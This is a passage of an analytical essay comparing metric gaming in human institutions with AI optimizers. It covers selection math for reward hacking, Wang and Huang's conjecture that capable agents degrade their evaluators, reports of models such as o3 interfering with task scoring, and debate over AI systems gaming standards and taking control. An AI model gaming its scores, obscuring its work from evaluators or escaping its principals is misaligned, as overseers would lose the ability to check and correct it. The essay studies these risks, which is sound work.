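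The prediction could fail if other cities start buying the programs with the highest ranks. Each program would stay the same, but more cities would use the ones that miss floods. The prediction could also fail for a system that had already learned from similar scores. METR suspects this of the models that cheat in its tests. A system that can read might respond to a score that has never affected it, because someone mentioned it.

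### A system selected on its score many times

The hospital's scheduling system is very different if its developer chose it by its score. Suppose the score is the share of patients seen within a time limit. The developer makes 1,000 versions, keeps the one with the highest score, makes 1,000 varied copies of it, and repeats the process. One version in 10,000 happens to cancel and rebook patients just before the limit, which restarts the clock. If any version that does this outscores every honest one, the chance that the trick has taken over after $R$ rounds is

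$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000R}.$$

If each version has a 0.01% chance of using a trick that games the metric, and each round of selection tests 1,000 new versions, the chance that at least one version has used the trick is 9.5% after one round, 86% after 20 and over 99% after 50. The calculation is the same whether the versions are neural networks, handwritten rules or timetables invented by managers.

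How quickly an optimizer finds a trick depends on how it searches. Suppose the trick requires two unrelated changes, each of which occurs in one version in 10,000 and is useless alone. Only one version in 100 million would have both, so the chance of finding the trick in 50 rounds is about 0.05%. A person who saw how the two changes fit together could use them on the first day, as the officials in Ovruch did with their receipts and storage agreements.

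Majka and El-Mhamdi address the separate question of how much harm selection does. They model optimization as choosing options that score above a rising threshold, so their results are useful even when nobody knows how an optimizer works. They distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises: the goal reaches its maximum and the score stays informative, the goal reaches its maximum but the score becomes less informative, the goal stays below its maximum, or the goal falls to its minimum.

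If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, the average value of the goal among options that score above a high threshold $m$ is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m,$$

where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ is the variance of the error, and $c$ is their covariance, which is negative when large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal. With $c=-1.5$, a goal variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, each extra point of score brings 1.25 points of real value. If the two variances are swapped, each extra point costs 0.25 points. (Majka and El-Mhamdi state the formula for goals that vary more than the error, but for bell curves it also holds in the opposite case.)

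An outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell these two situations apart. The hospital could, by sampling versions and asking patients how long they had waited, as the English surveys did. Even then, a relationship found among ordinary versions might not hold for the highest-scoring one.

### What carries over and what depends on the design

A gap between proxy and quality can arise without intent, but the proxy alone does not determine how large the gap is. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) sums up research on reward hacking by saying that the gap grows with pressure and "is a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". However, Ashton's two learning algorithms had the same barometer, and only one learned to press the button. The 20 models that Gray Swan tested also cheated at very different rates in the same scenarios.

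Two predictions do carry over to any optimizer that responds to its score and has limited resources. It will tend to neglect qualities that the score leaves out, unless they improve as a by-product of what the score rewards. The pressure to neglect them will also grow as more depends on the score. That pressure need not produce more gaming if there is no exploit within reach. Other predictions require some knowledge of the optimizer:

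| Prediction | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Which exploit it finds | The actions it can try and what it learned before |
| How soon it finds one | Whether it can work from the rules or needs feedback, and how many attempts it gets |
| Whether it conceals the exploit | Whether it can anticipate inspectors, or inspectors have already removed the exploits they could see |
| Whether a threat deters it | Whether it can register the threat and connect it to its own actions |

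Actual penalties work on more kinds of optimizer than threats do. If a penalty lowers the score used in training, even a learner with no foresight will tend to avoid whatever caused it, though it may then settle on a similar trick that nobody penalizes. A principal who doesn't know the optimizer's design is therefore safer checking real outcomes on random dates than relying on announced inspections to change its behavior.

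### How far economics can help

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI researchers should use economists' decades of research on principals and agents. Rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts: specifying everything takes too much effort, and some outcomes can't be verified or built into a reward. They call an AI system "weakly strategic" if it merely pursues a reward that differs from what people want, and "strongly strategic" if it might rewrite its reward or manipulate people. They consider the lessons from economics more speculative for strongly strategic systems.

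*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economics already has definitions for behaviour that AI researchers have recently given new names, such as "covert subversion".

The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a scenario in which AI systems game whatever standard people apply and eventually take control. The economist Robin Hanson used the same literature to argue in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear does not fit what economists know about agency failures. Economists measure such failures by "agency rents", the extra that an agent gains because its principal can't monitor it perfectly, and in most models these rents are modest. Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too if...* that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions being able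 to catch and punish AI systems.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) conclude that existing models do not settle the dispute. After a long search that included asking contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also found that small changes in assumptions can greatly alter the models' conclusions. Most of the models assume that courts will enforce any contract.

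Nearly all these models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, which is their most serious gap for predicting an unknown optimizer. This assumption rules out unforeseen exploits, so the models cannot be used to estimate the risk of one. Carlier and Davidson doubt that adding unforeseen actions to the models would help much, since the modeller would have to decide what those actions were and whether the principal had missed them.

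Hanson replied in the comments that principals in ordinary working relationships also don't know many things, and that people who think AI is radically different have to argue for it. He is right that an unrealistic assumption doesn't make a theory useless. The two-task model correctly describes how teachers neglect untested subjects, although no real teacher uses square roots to divide effort. But if economists have hardly studied principals who are weaker than their agents, the modest losses in their models are weak evidence of how large the losses would be in that case. Carlier and Davidson think new models could help estimate them.

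### From gaming an evaluation to weakening it

Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will go beyond gaming its evaluation and begin to degrade it. The agent would do this by spending some of its effort on producing work that is hard for the evaluator to judge, not by altering the evaluator's code.

An example made up for this purpose shows how that could happen. Suppose a system with $B$ units of effort does $\sqrt{B}$ of real work, and normally gets a score equal to its real work. By spending 4 units on making its work hard to check, it can get a score 25% higher than the real work it does with the remaining units. A system that cares only about its score would then behave as follows:

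| Effort available | Score if it only works | Score if it also confuses the evaluator | Real work it chooses to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| 11 | 3.32 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 3.54 | 2.83 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 3.46 |

At 12 units the system is more capable than at 11 but does less real work. Wang and Huang call a range where added capability reduces real work a "capability trap". In this example, real work returns to its earlier peak at about 15 units.

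The trap disappears if the evaluator improves along with the system. If confusing the evaluator always takes 40% of the system's effort, doing so earns only about 97% of the score from honest work, so honest work always scores higher. Wang and Huang assume instead that evaluation gets no better, and may get worse, as agents become more capable and their work becomes more complex. This is plausible for a long report but less so for a formal mathematical proof, which a computer can check at any length. They acknowledge that the assumption is open to doubt and that their proof is incomplete.

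Evidence from current systems doesn't settle the conjecture. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the scoring of its tasks, but the conjecture concerns a different kind of attack on evaluation. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, but it did not measure how hard the models' work was to judge. A proper test would compare similar systems at several levels of ability and have independent experts check whether evaluators missed more in the work of the more capable ones.

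The nearest human parallel is an institution that captures its inspectors, so that they protect it instead of checking it. Party officials in Chelyabinsk covered for a tank factory that reported unfinished work as finished, so the factory did not have to outwit them. In Wang and Huang's conjecture, by contrast, the evaluator may be completely honest but unable to keep up with the system it evaluates.

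Wang and Huang write that nobody has "cleanly observed" agents degrading their own contracts in human organizations. A less clean example may be the companies that lobbied against the cost measure in American job training. They helped remove part of an evaluation, though perhaps for good reason.

Capture of the human kind could also affect AI even if the AI does nothing to cause it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) points out that the same competitive pressures act on AI evaluation as on AI development. A company that wants to release a product may choose an easy test, however capable the product is. An outsider can look for this conflict of interest now, even if the system's design is unknown, whereas nobody knows where the conjectured threshold lies.

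### Neither a worst case nor a best case

Simpler optimizers are not necessarily easier to control than human institutions. People can read rules, recruit accomplices and lie, but a simple optimizer may get far more attempts. A school that receives its test results once a year needs 20 years for 20 rounds of trial and reward, while a program that receives a score 1,000 times a day needs about half an hour.

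Gasser and colleagues argue that institutions also have a safeguard that AI lacks. Somebody has to understand a test, devise a response and carry it out, and people often ignore even obvious ways to raise a number. They write that a model will not ignore them. This claim is too strong, because many evaluations never feed back into training, and the language models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on a simplified boat race settled for far fewer points than full laps would have earned.

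Human institutions can't be treated as the best case either, even though people game their scores despite having norms and fearing punishment. A robot may lack the norms that lead a human worker to walk around a vase, but it may also lack the motives behind some human fraud. It has no career to protect and no pupils it wants to save from repeating a year. A principal can also test a machine more thoroughly than they can test an employee, by running the same version thousands of times and changing one condition at a time.

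Copying an optimizer can leave the expected number of cheating cases unchanged but make them occur together. Suppose each of 1,000 teachers has an independent 5% chance of cheating. The district can expect about 50 cases, and an investigator who finds one learns little about the other classrooms. If copies of one program teach all 1,000 classes, and the program has a 5% chance of cheating, the expected number is still 50, but there will probably be no cases, and otherwise there may be 1,000. The district may find the problem more easily, since any classroom would reveal it, but it will have no honest classrooms for comparison.

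The comparison with human institutions is also limited because dismissing a worker or enforcing a contract in court might have no equivalent that works on a system more powerful than its principal. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying national leaders killed by their own guards, which they consider closer to many AI risk scenarios than the usual models of employment. Such cases could help identify what makes a powerful agent dangerous, but they are a poor guide to how often one turns on its principal, because histories record assassinations but rarely count the guards who stayed loyal.
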